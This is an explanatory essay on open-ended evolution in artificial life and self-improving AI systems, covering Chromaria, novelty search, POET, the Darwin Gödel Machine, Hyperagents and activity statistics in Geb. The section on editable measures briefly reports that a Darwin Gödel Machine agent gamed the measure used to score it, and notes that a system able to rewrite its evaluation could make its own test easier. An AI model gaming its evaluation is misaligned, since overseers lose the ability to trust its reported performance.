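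The same runs show that the measures can mislead. They scored highest for diversity of colour, even though by the end no creature was planting and the visible world had stopped changing. The population was still reproducing and mutating, so its colours stayed varied, but only creatures that asked to plant left bodies in the landscape.

The results on how strict a minimal criterion should be may be more useful than the test of whether one is necessary. Soros and colleagues point out that many artificial worlds have a minimal criterion that nobody has described as one. In PolyWorld, creatures with neural networks must survive long enough to mate, and others can kill them for food. The difficulty of surviving that long depends on many details of the design. If it is too hard, evolution might stall for a reason unrelated to whether fitness is endogenous.

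### Selection without ranking

In Chromaria, every creature that plants gets a turn to reproduce. Selection still occurs because some lineages' offspring manage to plant more often than others'.

Suppose two lineages each have 50 of the 100 places in the queue. Sixty per cent of the first lineage's offspring manage to plant, compared with 40 per cent of the second's. After every parent has had one turn, the first lineage has 30 new members and the second has 20. The 50 oldest members then leave. If 25 come from each lineage, the first now has 55 places and the second 45.

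In general, let *x* be the first lineage's share of the queue, and let *p* and *q* be the proportions of offspring that pass in the first and second lineages. If both lineages lose members in proportion to their size, the first lineage's share after one round is:

*x* + *x*(1 − *x*)(*p* − *q*)

The first lineage keeps growing as long as *p* is greater than *q*. In the example, it would have about 89 places after ten rounds, even though no program ever compared the two lineages.

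Chromaria's creatures also compete in a hidden way, for a fixed number of places in the queue. A creature leaves the queue once 100 others have planted after it. If half of all offspring succeed, this takes about 200 turns, which gives each creature about two chances to reproduce. A member of the first lineage then has 1.2 successful offspring on average, and a member of the second has 0.8. If everyone else's offspring succeeded more often, both would leave the queue sooner and have fewer successful offspring. Soros and Stanley are right that Chromaria has no explicit competition, but because of this hidden competition, they may have been too quick to rule out activity statistics, which measure how long evolved components persist. They set these statistics aside because they track adaptation, and Chromaria was meant to do without explicit competition.

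There is also evidence of selection in the 2016 results. In the runs with a criterion, the proportion of creatures that planted about doubled. A more colourful landscape could explain some of this increase, because it makes a match easier to find. But the proportion also rose under the strict rule, where the landscape hardly changed, so the creatures were probably getting better at planting.

Pass-or-fail selection is weaker than ranking in that it doesn't distinguish between lineages whose offspring pass equally often, however different they are. Mutation can therefore carry these lineages in new directions without penalty. But selection still favours lineages whose offspring pass reliably. If copying a common colour is the safest way to pass, most of the population may end up copying it. The strict runs, in which few colours were safe, stayed close to where they had started.

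### Mazes that qualify their solvers

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, applied the idea to a population of mazes and a population of neural networks that navigate them, with each population providing the other's criterion. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which presents a later method based on this one, explains that each network must solve at least one maze and each maze must be solvable by at least one network.

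When a mutation adds a wall to a maze, the new maze joins the population only if at least one solver can get through it. A solver that can get through only the new maze then qualifies too, though it would have failed before the wall appeared. Each population thus creates opportunities for the other, as trees did for giraffes.

The minimal criterion also prevents mazes from becoming impossible, because they can become harder only if some solver can already solve the harder ones. A rule that rewarded mazes for defeating solvers, as Hillis rewarded his lists, would give the best score to a maze that defeated every solver, leaving the solvers with nothing to learn from.

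The rule does not force the mazes to become harder, because an easy maze and the network that solves it can both keep qualifying forever. Complexity may increase anyway if the first mazes are so simple that most changes make them more complicated. Brant and Stanley found that a single run produced many different mazes and many different ways through them, and that the mazes became more complex as they evolved. The method did this without novelty search's usual record of past behaviours or any measure of how much behaviours differ. They call it a step towards genuinely open-ended algorithms.

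In the original method, the program also compared individuals' genes to keep the populations varied. A later version limited resources instead, and another let the mazes grow without a fixed bound. Larger mazes give evolution more to explore, although the new opportunities are all still mazes.

### What the designer decides and what the creatures decide

The four questions about fitness have mixed answers in Chromaria. A program outside the population makes all the copies, and the designer can stop it. The designer sets the criterion, which no creature can change. The creatures create new ways of meeting it, because their bodies become ground for others. The world is closed, since nothing can enter it except what evolves from the original seed.

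The designer of Chromaria therefore specifies fitness, but a creature's chances also depend on which others planted before it. If Chromaria does keep producing novelty, open-ended evolution requires neither endogenous fitness nor self-reproduction.

That remains doubtful because the rule depends only on the proportions of eight colours. The colour test treats two creatures with different shapes and patterns as identical if their proportions are the same, although Soros and Stanley describe the possible colour matches as unlimited. In the forgiving runs, the population eventually visited all 216 colour cells. Routes and body shapes can keep varying after that, but this would be exploratory novelty in Taylor's sense, since a description of the world at the start would already cover it. *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* (2019) objects more broadly that Chromaria, Tierra and several other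 worlds confine evolution to heavily constrained environments and organisms made of ready-made building blocks. It turns instead to cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple local rules.

A minimal criterion can also be much closer to endogenous fitness than Chromaria's is. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes a world of 200 by 400 cells that can hold thousands of agents and runs for a million time steps without a reset. Whether an agent reproduces or dies depends on its energy, which depends on its age and what it eats. Food grows mainly near other food, so agents that eat too much can strip an area bare. The designer chose the criterion, as in the untimed pond, but the agents' eating affects one another's chances of meeting it.

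Supporters of endogenous fitness can still object to the comparison with nature. Soros and Stanley treat survival and self-copying as the minimal criterion on Earth, but nobody enforces it; an organism that cannot reproduce leaves no offspring. When no separate rule governs reproduction, organisms can also change what reproduction requires, as Tierra's parasites did. No creature in Chromaria could find a similar way around the need to plant.

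Soros and Stanley see this as partly an advantage, because a criterion is meant to keep organisms from becoming too simple. The parasites in Ray's Tierra are a difficult case for that reasoning, since they were simpler than their hosts yet kept the communities more varied. Requiring every program to carry its own copying routine would have excluded them.

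## The case that designers can specify the search for novelty

A minimal criterion leaves room for new forms but doesn't reward them. In Chromaria, a lineage that kept copying one safe colour could keep reproducing for the whole run. A designer who wants new forms can instead select organisms for being different or interesting. The designer would then control selection without having to know in advance what it will produce, and the organisms would not have to copy themselves or set their own conditions for success.

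### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley set out novelty search in their 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives*. They gave up objectives because the steps towards a goal often look nothing like the goal. A robot in a maze may have to move away from the exit to reach it, and a score based on closeness to the exit penalises that move.

The designer first chooses a descriptor, a set of numbers that summarises what an individual did. For a maze robot this can be the place where it stopped. The program keeps an archive of earlier descriptors and compares each new individual *x* with its *k* nearest neighbours, *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>, in the archive and the current population. If *d* is the distance between two descriptors, the novelty of *x* is the average distance to those neighbours:

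*ρ*(*x*) = [*d*(*x*, *μ*<sub>1</sub>) + *d*(*x*, *μ*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *d*(*x*, *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>)] / *k*

Suppose a maze has its exit at (7, 2) on a map marked in metres. Three earlier robots stopped in a dead end, at (5, 0), (8, 0) and (9, 0), with a wall between them and the exit. Robot X now stops in the same dead end, while Y tries a side passage. After Y has joined the archive, Z stops exactly where Y did. The table uses *k* = 2 and, to keep the sums short, counts only archived robots as neighbours.

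| Robot | Where it stopped | Metres from exit | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (7, 0) | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Y | (5, −4) | 6.3 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| Z | (5, −4) | 6.3 | 0 and 4 | 2 |

A score for closeness to the exit would favour X, but novelty search favours Y. Z did the same thing as Y but gets less than half Y's score because Y did it first. In the notation used for fixed scores, novelty has the form *w*(*x*, *P*), where *P* includes past as well as living individuals. Because novelty depends on *P*, the argument from fixed scores does not apply to it directly.

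Some researchers call novelty search "intrinsic" because its target depends on the current population. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, use the word for any system whose current state, rather than a predetermined goal, shapes what counts as fit. Taylor calls the same method extrinsic, but the disagreement is only about vocabulary. The designer specifies the fitness, although the ranking changes as the population does.

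The weak point is the descriptor, which here records only where a robot stops. Two robots that stop in the same place count as identical even if one rolled there and the other learned to climb. Suppose the maze is ten metres square and the program archives a stopping place only if it is at least a metre from all the others. Circles of half a metre's radius around the archived points cannot overlap, and they all fit inside a square 11 metres across, so the archive can hold at most 154 points. Once it is full, no robot can add to it, however inventive its way of moving. A more detailed descriptor would raise the limit, but the designer would have to guess which details will matter.

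### Changing the tasks and judging their interest

If the maze limits what the robots can do, the designer can let the maze change too. POET, the successor to Brant and Stanley's coevolving mazes, does this with simulated walkers, each paired with its own terrain. The program trains each walker on its terrain and mutates old terrains to make new ones. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, favoring unfamiliar ones. It also periodically tests walkers on one another's terrains and transfers those that do well.

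In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give the most importance to POET's transfers of walkers between terrains. These transfers eventually let walkers cross terrains that no walker could have learned to cross by training on them directly. As in the maze, the way to a skill may lead through a terrain that doesn't resemble the one where the skill is needed. But Hughes and colleagues expect POET to plateau once its walkers can cross every terrain that the designer's parameters can describe. Removing the designer's rule for selecting terrains would not prevent this, because even self-copying walkers that nobody scored would run out of new terrains.

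A larger space of tasks creates a different problem, because most of the tasks are not worth learning. After an agent has learned to fetch three blocks, it could learn to fetch four, then five, and a distance formula might count each as new. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, looks for tasks the agent is able to learn. It uses a language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of human writing, to pick the ones people would probably find interesting, given what the agent can already do. A later version, OMNI-EPIC, produces new environments as code, so it doesn't depend on a short list of terrain parameters.

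With OMNI, designers don't have to write a formula for interestingness, but they still choose the model that judges it. That model's judgments are based on what people had written by the time it was trained.

### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Hughes and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, turned the idea of a judge into a definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be organisms, game-playing programs, research papers or anything else. An observer watches and tries to predict what will come. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the size of the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

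1. Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*′)] > E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is always on the way.
2. Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[*ℓ*(*t*′, *T*)] < E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails the first condition. The observer soon learns what static is like, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random channels, the observer may encounter novelty but doesn't learn, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

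These conditions exclude a lot of meaningless variety, but they let some through. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and moves a counter one step right for heads and one step left for tails. If the observer measures error by squaring it, the best prediction is always that the counter will be where it was last seen. Each unseen toss adds 1 to the expected squared error, so the error is *T* − *t*:

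| Positions seen | Error for position 4 | Error for position 5 | Error for position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors keep growing along each row and shrinking down each column forever, so the counter is open-ended for this observer. Hughes and colleagues can answer this, because they let the observer's measure of error express what the observer finds interesting, and hardly anyone cares where a counter is. That is reasonable, but the choice of observer then determines much of what the word "interesting" determined in older definitions.

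Hughes and colleagues relate their definition to the four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed. They regard learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, since it excludes sequences that amount to noise much as the criterion excludes individuals that do nothing worthwhile. They match novelty to the conditions on new opportunities and unlimited complexity. Their definition also bars the observer from interfering with the system, which they compare to the requirement that individuals decide for themselves how to interact with their world.

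The comparison between a minimal criterion and an outside observer is loose in one respect, because whatever fails the criterion leaves no offspring, while the observer's opinion has no effect on its own. The observer's judgements become a form of selection only when a designer builds the observer into the system and uses them to steer the search. Hughes and colleagues call an observer used this way a proxy observer, and OMNI's language model is an example.

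They also drop the requirement that the system evolve. One of their examples is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Its successive versions surprised expert players, who could still improve by studying its moves. AlphaGo had a fixed goal, to win, and no population of reproducing individuals. If it counts as open-ended, open-endedness in this sense cannot require endogenous fitness. But Packard, Ray and Holland were interested in evolving populations, and AlphaGo doesn't show what such populations need.

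Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on the observer and the length of time. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo. AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, keeps acquiring surprising skills for about a month before the novelty begins to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

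In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing and added an archive like the one in novelty search.

The individuals are coding agents, each consisting of a language model together with the software that gives it tools and instructions. The language model stays fixed while the agents rewrite the software. The first agent was deliberately simple: it could run commands, and could view or overwrite files only as a whole. The system then repeated these steps:

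1. The program picks parents from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a parent's failed attempt at a task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

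The last step is a minimal criterion. A child that scores worse than its parent still gets in, provided that it could in turn modify itself. Ranking returns when the program chooses parents. Let *α* be the proportion of tasks an agent has solved and *n* the number of its children that can edit code. The agent's weight is

*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. For example, in an archive of three agents:

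| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 7% |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 77% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.1 | 15% |

C solves as many tasks as B but has already had four chances to lead to progress. A performs poorly but still has some chance.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. They then compared the full system with three reduced versions. These are the scores of the best agents, on subsets of the benchmarks:

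| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement: the first agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No open-ended exploration: each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy: the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had gained tools for viewing and replacing parts of files, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

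Removing the archive hurt performance most, because one bad modification then made all later ones harder. The greedy version did better, but still fell well short of the full system. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent may partly explain why, since it includes two points where a child scored below its parent, and a greedy rule would probably have abandoned that line. Spending also differed between versions. The full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, while the versions without exploration or self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

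The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. With a newer model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the first agent. The best Polyglot agent gained little more than one percentage point when Zhang and colleagues changed its model.

The results are good evidence for keeping many variants and returning to unpromising ones. They are weaker evidence for rewarding novelty, because the system never measures it. Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1 / (1 + *n*) a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on *n*, the number of children a variant has. A child that behaved exactly like its parent would receive the full bonus until it had children of its own.

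The results also don't show whether a longer run would bring further gains, a question Zhang and colleagues leave open. The benchmark can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, and an agent that solves every task is no longer eligible to be a parent. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve alongside the agents, as the terrains do in POET.

In this system, the parent writes its child's code, but the designer's program selects which parents reproduce, and no agent can edit that program. The designer therefore specifies fitness, though researchers dispute whether this is breeding or something closer to free evolution.

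### What the successors changed

Later systems mostly kept the outer loop and changed what happens inside it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises it, judges an agent by the performance of its descendants because the agent's own score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces this measure to the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure brings selection closer to biologists' retrospective notion of fitness, although a benchmark still scores the descendants.

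*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) improves the modification step by comparing how several agents attempted the same task to find traits worth passing on. Group-Evolving Agents, another 2026 system, makes groups the unit of evolution and lets their members share experience.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious change. It introduces the hyperagent, a single program that contains both the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications, and can edit both. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure analysed failures and proposed improvements. It also helped that the tests and the self-modification were both coding, so an agent that got better at one probably got better at the other. An agent whose task was writing poetry would not have that advantage.

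The researchers tried this on two tasks outside ordinary coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians over five runs, on test tasks that the agents had not seen:

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
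| Hyperagents with a fixed modifier | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored zero on paper review because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so the measured gain is exaggerated. Hyperagents' advantage over the older system, which people had redesigned by hand for each task, was not statistically significant. Hyperagents roughly matched that system without needing the redesign.

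A further experiment suggests that the modifying part had learned something general. The researchers moved hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, and allowed 50 rounds of improvement. Moving only the modifying part produced a gain of 0.620, almost the same as moving the whole agent, compared with a gain of 0.100 from moving only the part that does tasks.

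*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and a similar system as "fully open-ended", but the Hyperagents researchers say their results do not establish unbounded improvement. They point out that the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents were fixed.

### Opponents that keep changing

A designer can also keep the rule and change the competitors. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Core War, a game in which programs can overwrite one another. The title refers to a hypothesis in biology that organisms must keep adapting just to keep up with others that are also adapting.

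The system starts with one Core War program, or warrior. In each round, it searches for a new warrior that can beat all the previous winners together, using a language model to write and mutate candidates. The search sorts candidates into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each cell. The grid stops a single good design from displacing everything else, and results got worse when the researchers removed it.

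A battle between *N* warriors spreads *N* points evenly over its duration, and the warriors alive at each moment split that moment's points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. A warrior's score therefore depends on which others are present, as fitness does in nature, but the designer writes the scoring rule and runs all the copying.

Searching against just one human-written opponent produced narrow specialists. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or draw with 96.3 per cent of 294 human designs, but a single warrior did so against only 27.9 per cent on average. Over successive rounds against a growing list of opponents, warriors became more general and did better against human designs they had not previously faced.

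Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the winners' patterns of success and failure against 317 human designs also grew more similar, although their code did not. Behaviour within each run changed more slowly as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues expected some slowing, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the opposition, falling from half with two opponents to a tenth with ten. They did not expect separate runs to converge. The convergence was weak, and they could detect it only by pooling many runs.

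Keeping old opponents reduces circular contests, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When warriors faced up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest, such cycles fell by 77 per cent. But keeping old opponents also makes the target increasingly stable. In this system, changing the opponents did more to produce robust warriors than to keep producing new kinds. The old winners also never adapt in return, and Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once. Their measure of behaviour would miss any new tactic that left a warrior's results against the 317 human designs unchanged.

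### Whether the measure can change too

Critics can fairly object that any fixed distance, benchmark or judge determines in advance which differences count. The maze archive fills up because its descriptor records only positions, and a coding benchmark can't reward a skill that none of its tasks needs. POET's limit is different because it comes from the terrains available. Endogenous fitness would help with limits set by the measure, because an organism that finds a new way to survive benefits from it even if no one thought to measure it.

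*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if a self-improving system's outside resources stay fixed, a single general procedure could simulate everything that its growing archive and editable improver do. So neither takes the system beyond what was computable from the start. This abstract limit may matter little in practice because, as Taylor argued, a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for anyone to exhaust.

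Defenders of designer-specified novelty can reply that the measure need not stay fixed. POET keeps a terrain partly because different walkers perform differently on it, so the standard shifts as the walkers change. A program can also learn the descriptor from the forms that have appeared. Lorantos and Spector worked with Lenia, a family of cellular automata whose smoothly changing patterns can resemble living things. A neural network learned to compress each pattern into a short list of numbers from which it could roughly rebuild the pattern, and the distance between two lists measured how different the patterns were. Nobody had to choose traits such as size or speed in advance as the basis for comparison.

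Their experiment provides little evidence of how much this helps. They compared a rule that rewarded only stability with one that also rewarded being unusual and being in a thinly populated region of the learned space. Over 50 runs of each, variety was 0.91 per cent higher under the second rule, and their measure of complexity was 1.06 per cent lower. Both differences were statistically significant but very small. Since both versions used the learned descriptor, the experiment also could not show whether learning it was better than choosing it by hand.

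A learned measure can miss the start of something important, because a network that learns to rebuild patterns will tend to ignore small details. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed set of data cannot be endlessly novel to an observer who has learned that data. A language model with fixed training, used as a judge, might similarly fail to recognise something worthwhile that no human had yet written about. Retraining the judge on what the system produces would help, but someone would have to decide what it should be trained to rate highly.

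The designer could leave that decision to the system. *Hyperagents* explains that if a fixed component limits what a system can become, adding another fixed component to improve the first only moves the limit up a level. One way out is to make everything editable, including the evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues report preliminary work on letting agents improve the rule for choosing parents. In their main experiments they kept both that rule and the evaluation fixed, partly for safety. The Darwin Gödel Machine project gave a practical reason for caution when it reported that an agent had gamed the measure used to score it. A system that could rewrite its own evaluation might make the test easier, and the designer would no longer be specifying what counts as success.

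People could instead revise the measure as the system runs. This partly answers the argument from fixed scores, because they would only need to recognise promising results as they appeared, not foresee every challenge. But Hughes and colleagues note that once artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system stops being open-ended for human observers, and people can no longer guide it in an informed way. They also regard steering such a system towards an objective without ending its open-endedness as an unsolved problem, even while people can still learn from its artifacts.

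## Which systems have kept producing novelty, and by what measure

A single system that kept evolving new forms without endogenous fitness would show that open-ended evolution doesn't require it. Recognising such a system is hard because a population can change constantly without producing anything new, and every run ends at some point. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to identify these systems using statistics from long runs. The best-known statistics measure how long evolved components last. They gave one famous positive result, for a system called Geb, and researchers have long argued about what it means.

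### Counting what persists

Activity statistics, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed, rest on the idea that a useful innovation stays in use. The researcher first decides which components to count, such as genes, whole genotypes or species. Each component gets a counter that goes up by one at every time step when the component exists. An invented population might have had these genes by its sixth step:

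| Gene | Steps at which it existed | Counter at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Q | 1 and 2 | 0, because it is extinct |
| R | 3 to 6 | 4 |
| S | 6 | 1 |

Three genes exist at step 6, so the diversity is 3. The total activity is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, and the mean activity is 11/3, or about 3.7. New activity includes only components whose counters have just become high enough to suggest they are useful. If that means counters from 3 to 5, only R qualifies, and new activity is 4/3, or about 1.3.

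New activity matters because the other numbers can grow after evolution has stopped. If P, R and S persisted forever and no other gene appeared, total activity would still rise by 3 at every step.

Genes can also last through luck. To measure this, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, ran a control called a neutral shadow. Whenever an organism was born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow organism reproduced, with the same mutation rate. Whenever one died, a random shadow organism died too. No gene in the shadow could last because it was useful, so activity in the real run counted as adaptive only where it exceeded the shadow's. They then defined three classes of long-term behaviour:

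| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows, and Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

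Echo is Holland's world of agents that gather resources, fight and trade. Bedau and colleagues call its fitness endogenous. They varied its mutation rate, how often agents interacted and the tax on their resources, but Echo never got beyond class 2 because its diversity always levelled off. Together with the stasis that ended Ray's runs of Tierra, this is good evidence that endogenous fitness isn't sufficient for open-ended evolution.

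The comparison with fossils is less secure. Bedau and colleagues used two sets of fossil records, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. They did not use a neutral shadow for either, arguing that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving a fossil. They also acknowledged that researchers have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which can make diversity seem to rise.

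Their definition of "unbounded" is also strict. A quantity must keep growing at least in proportion to time, so one that grew more and more slowly would count as bounded even if it had no upper limit.

### What MODES adds

Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar, Michael Wiser and Charles Ofria published another set of measures, the MODES toolbox, in 2019. It filters out short-lived lineages by counting only organisms that still have descendants after a set time. Among these organisms, it measures how much the population's composition has changed, how many types are entirely new, how complex the most complex individual is, and how ecologically diverse the population is.

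Measuring change and novelty separately identifies populations that only cycle through the same few forms, because their change stays positive indefinitely while their novelty falls to zero after one cycle. According to Taylor and colleagues, Dolson presented the four quantities in MODES (change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity) as possible barriers to open-endedness. A system can't produce novelty without change, and it can't keep gaining complexity or ecological diversity without novelty. MODES can therefore help locate where a system gets stuck, which a single verdict of "open-ended" or "not open-ended" wouldn't show.

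*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both sets of measures. It argues that researchers choose the components for activity statistics arbitrarily, and that the counters don't register when a component acquires a new function. If feathers first kept an animal warm and later helped it fly, their counter would keep rising without recording the new use. The paper also argues that some MODES measures make sense only in Avida, a descendant of Tierra.

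### Geb passes the test

Alastair Channon built Geb to have no fitness function. Its agents live on a 20-by-20 grid, with at most one agent per square. An agent can turn, move forward, and kill or mate with the agent in front of it. Each agent is controlled by an evolved neural network that takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. There is no food to find, so the only challenge comes from other agents. An agent dies only when another agent kills it or a newborn takes its square.

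An agent in Geb can start reproduction, but the program carries it out by combining the two parents' genes, flipping one bit and putting the child on the grid. Geb therefore has endogenous fitness without self-reproduction in Ray's sense.

In every run described in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006), the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate. Its members kept one another active with their signals. Agents that Channon called rebels then evolved to pick up those signals, turn towards the circling agents and attack. After that, the networks became too complicated for him to follow, so he used activity statistics instead.

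Channon treated parts of the genetic rules that build Geb's networks as the components, and every 1,000 steps he recorded which ones existed. A typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. Mean activity kept rising well above the shadow's, and new components kept becoming established. Diversity was necessarily bounded, because the world had room for only 400 agents and the networks were limited in size. Channon classed this as a second variety of class 3, because Geb's components kept accumulating activity, while the fossil record had qualified through its growing number of families.

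After his system passed the test, Channon looked for faults in the test itself. He found that the shadow drifts under random selection. After a few million steps, its population has little in common with the real one, so it no longer shows what luck would do to the real population. He also pointed out that when diversity is bounded, keeping a single gene forever is enough to make the mean rise without limit.

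His revised method resets the shadow to match the real population after every snapshot, then compares the two gene by gene. If a gene is present at 100 snapshots, and random selection would have kept it at 70 of them, its adaptive activity is 30. A gene that makes no difference to survival should have an activity near zero. He also required the median activity to keep rising, which a few very old genes can't cause.

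Geb passed again in 15 of 20 new runs. Three of the others effectively died out, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small populations, which is plausible, but a quarter of the runs still stopped producing novelty for a fairly basic reason.

### Whether persistence shows adaptation

Andrew Stout and Lee Spector tried to break the revised test by getting a class 3 result from systems that nobody would think lifelike, and failed. Channon reports that they found simple fitness functions forced a trade-off between producing innovations and keeping them. Passing would need a function that always required new adaptations without making earlier ones useless, which they thought "probably not achievable by any simple, 'uninteresting' fitness function". This supports the argument from fixed scores, although a system with a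 complicated fitness function might still pass.

The trade-off also shows that the test suits some kinds of novelty better than others. In novelty search, a behaviour loses its value once the archive contains it, so the genes behind it may soon disappear. A system could therefore keep producing new behaviours and still score badly for persistence.

The main doubt about Geb is whether its new genes amount to new ways of life. Observers have reported following, fleeing and mimicry, but Channon concedes that identifying new behaviours becomes impossible in practice as the agents grow more complex. Perhaps the agents only keep changing their signals so that rivals can't exploit them. New genes would then keep spreading because they were useful, but the novelty would be exploratory, since an observer would see the same kind of contest throughout. At the York workshop, Channon named long sequences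 of evolved behaviours as something the field had yet to demonstrate conclusively.

The choice of components also affects the result. Channon first counted entire genetic rules, but mutations with no effect kept turning old rules into new ones and resetting their counters. Counting only the parts that such mutations rarely touch was a reasonable fix, although another researcher might have chosen different parts. David Ackley raised a more basic problem at York, which is that researchers who decide in advance what the components are can't detect when a new kind emerges, such as a many-celled body in a world of single cells.

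*Biomaker CA* (2023), which grows simulated plants from cellular automata, objects that Geb's environment is too simple to offer a clear path to more interesting worlds. It leaves open whether Geb's classification is right.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon tested how complex agents become as the world and the limit on neurons grow. He measured an agent's complexity as the number of different genes involved in building its neural network. The grid's sides ranged from 10 to 80 squares and the limit on neurons from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. Raising only one of these eventually stopped increasing the maximum complexity. Raising both kept increasing it, but only logarithmically.

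Logarithmic growth means that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of complexity. If doubling both the maximum population and the neuron limit added one gene, adding ten genes would require multiplying both by 1,024. Geb's complexity does grow with its resources, which might not be true of many other worlds. But no affordable computer could raise it much further, and some of Channon's runs already took years.

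### Fixed rewards in Avida

Avida's programs copy their own instructions, as Tierra's do, but the designer can also make a program run faster as a reward for doing calculations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami rewarded nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, called EQU, compares two strings of ones and zeros and outputs a one wherever they match. The programs had only one logic instruction and had to use it at least five times to perform EQU.

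The ancestor could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the nine functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the designers rewarded all nine functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. No particular simpler function was essential, and some mutations on the way to EQU were harmful when they first appeared.

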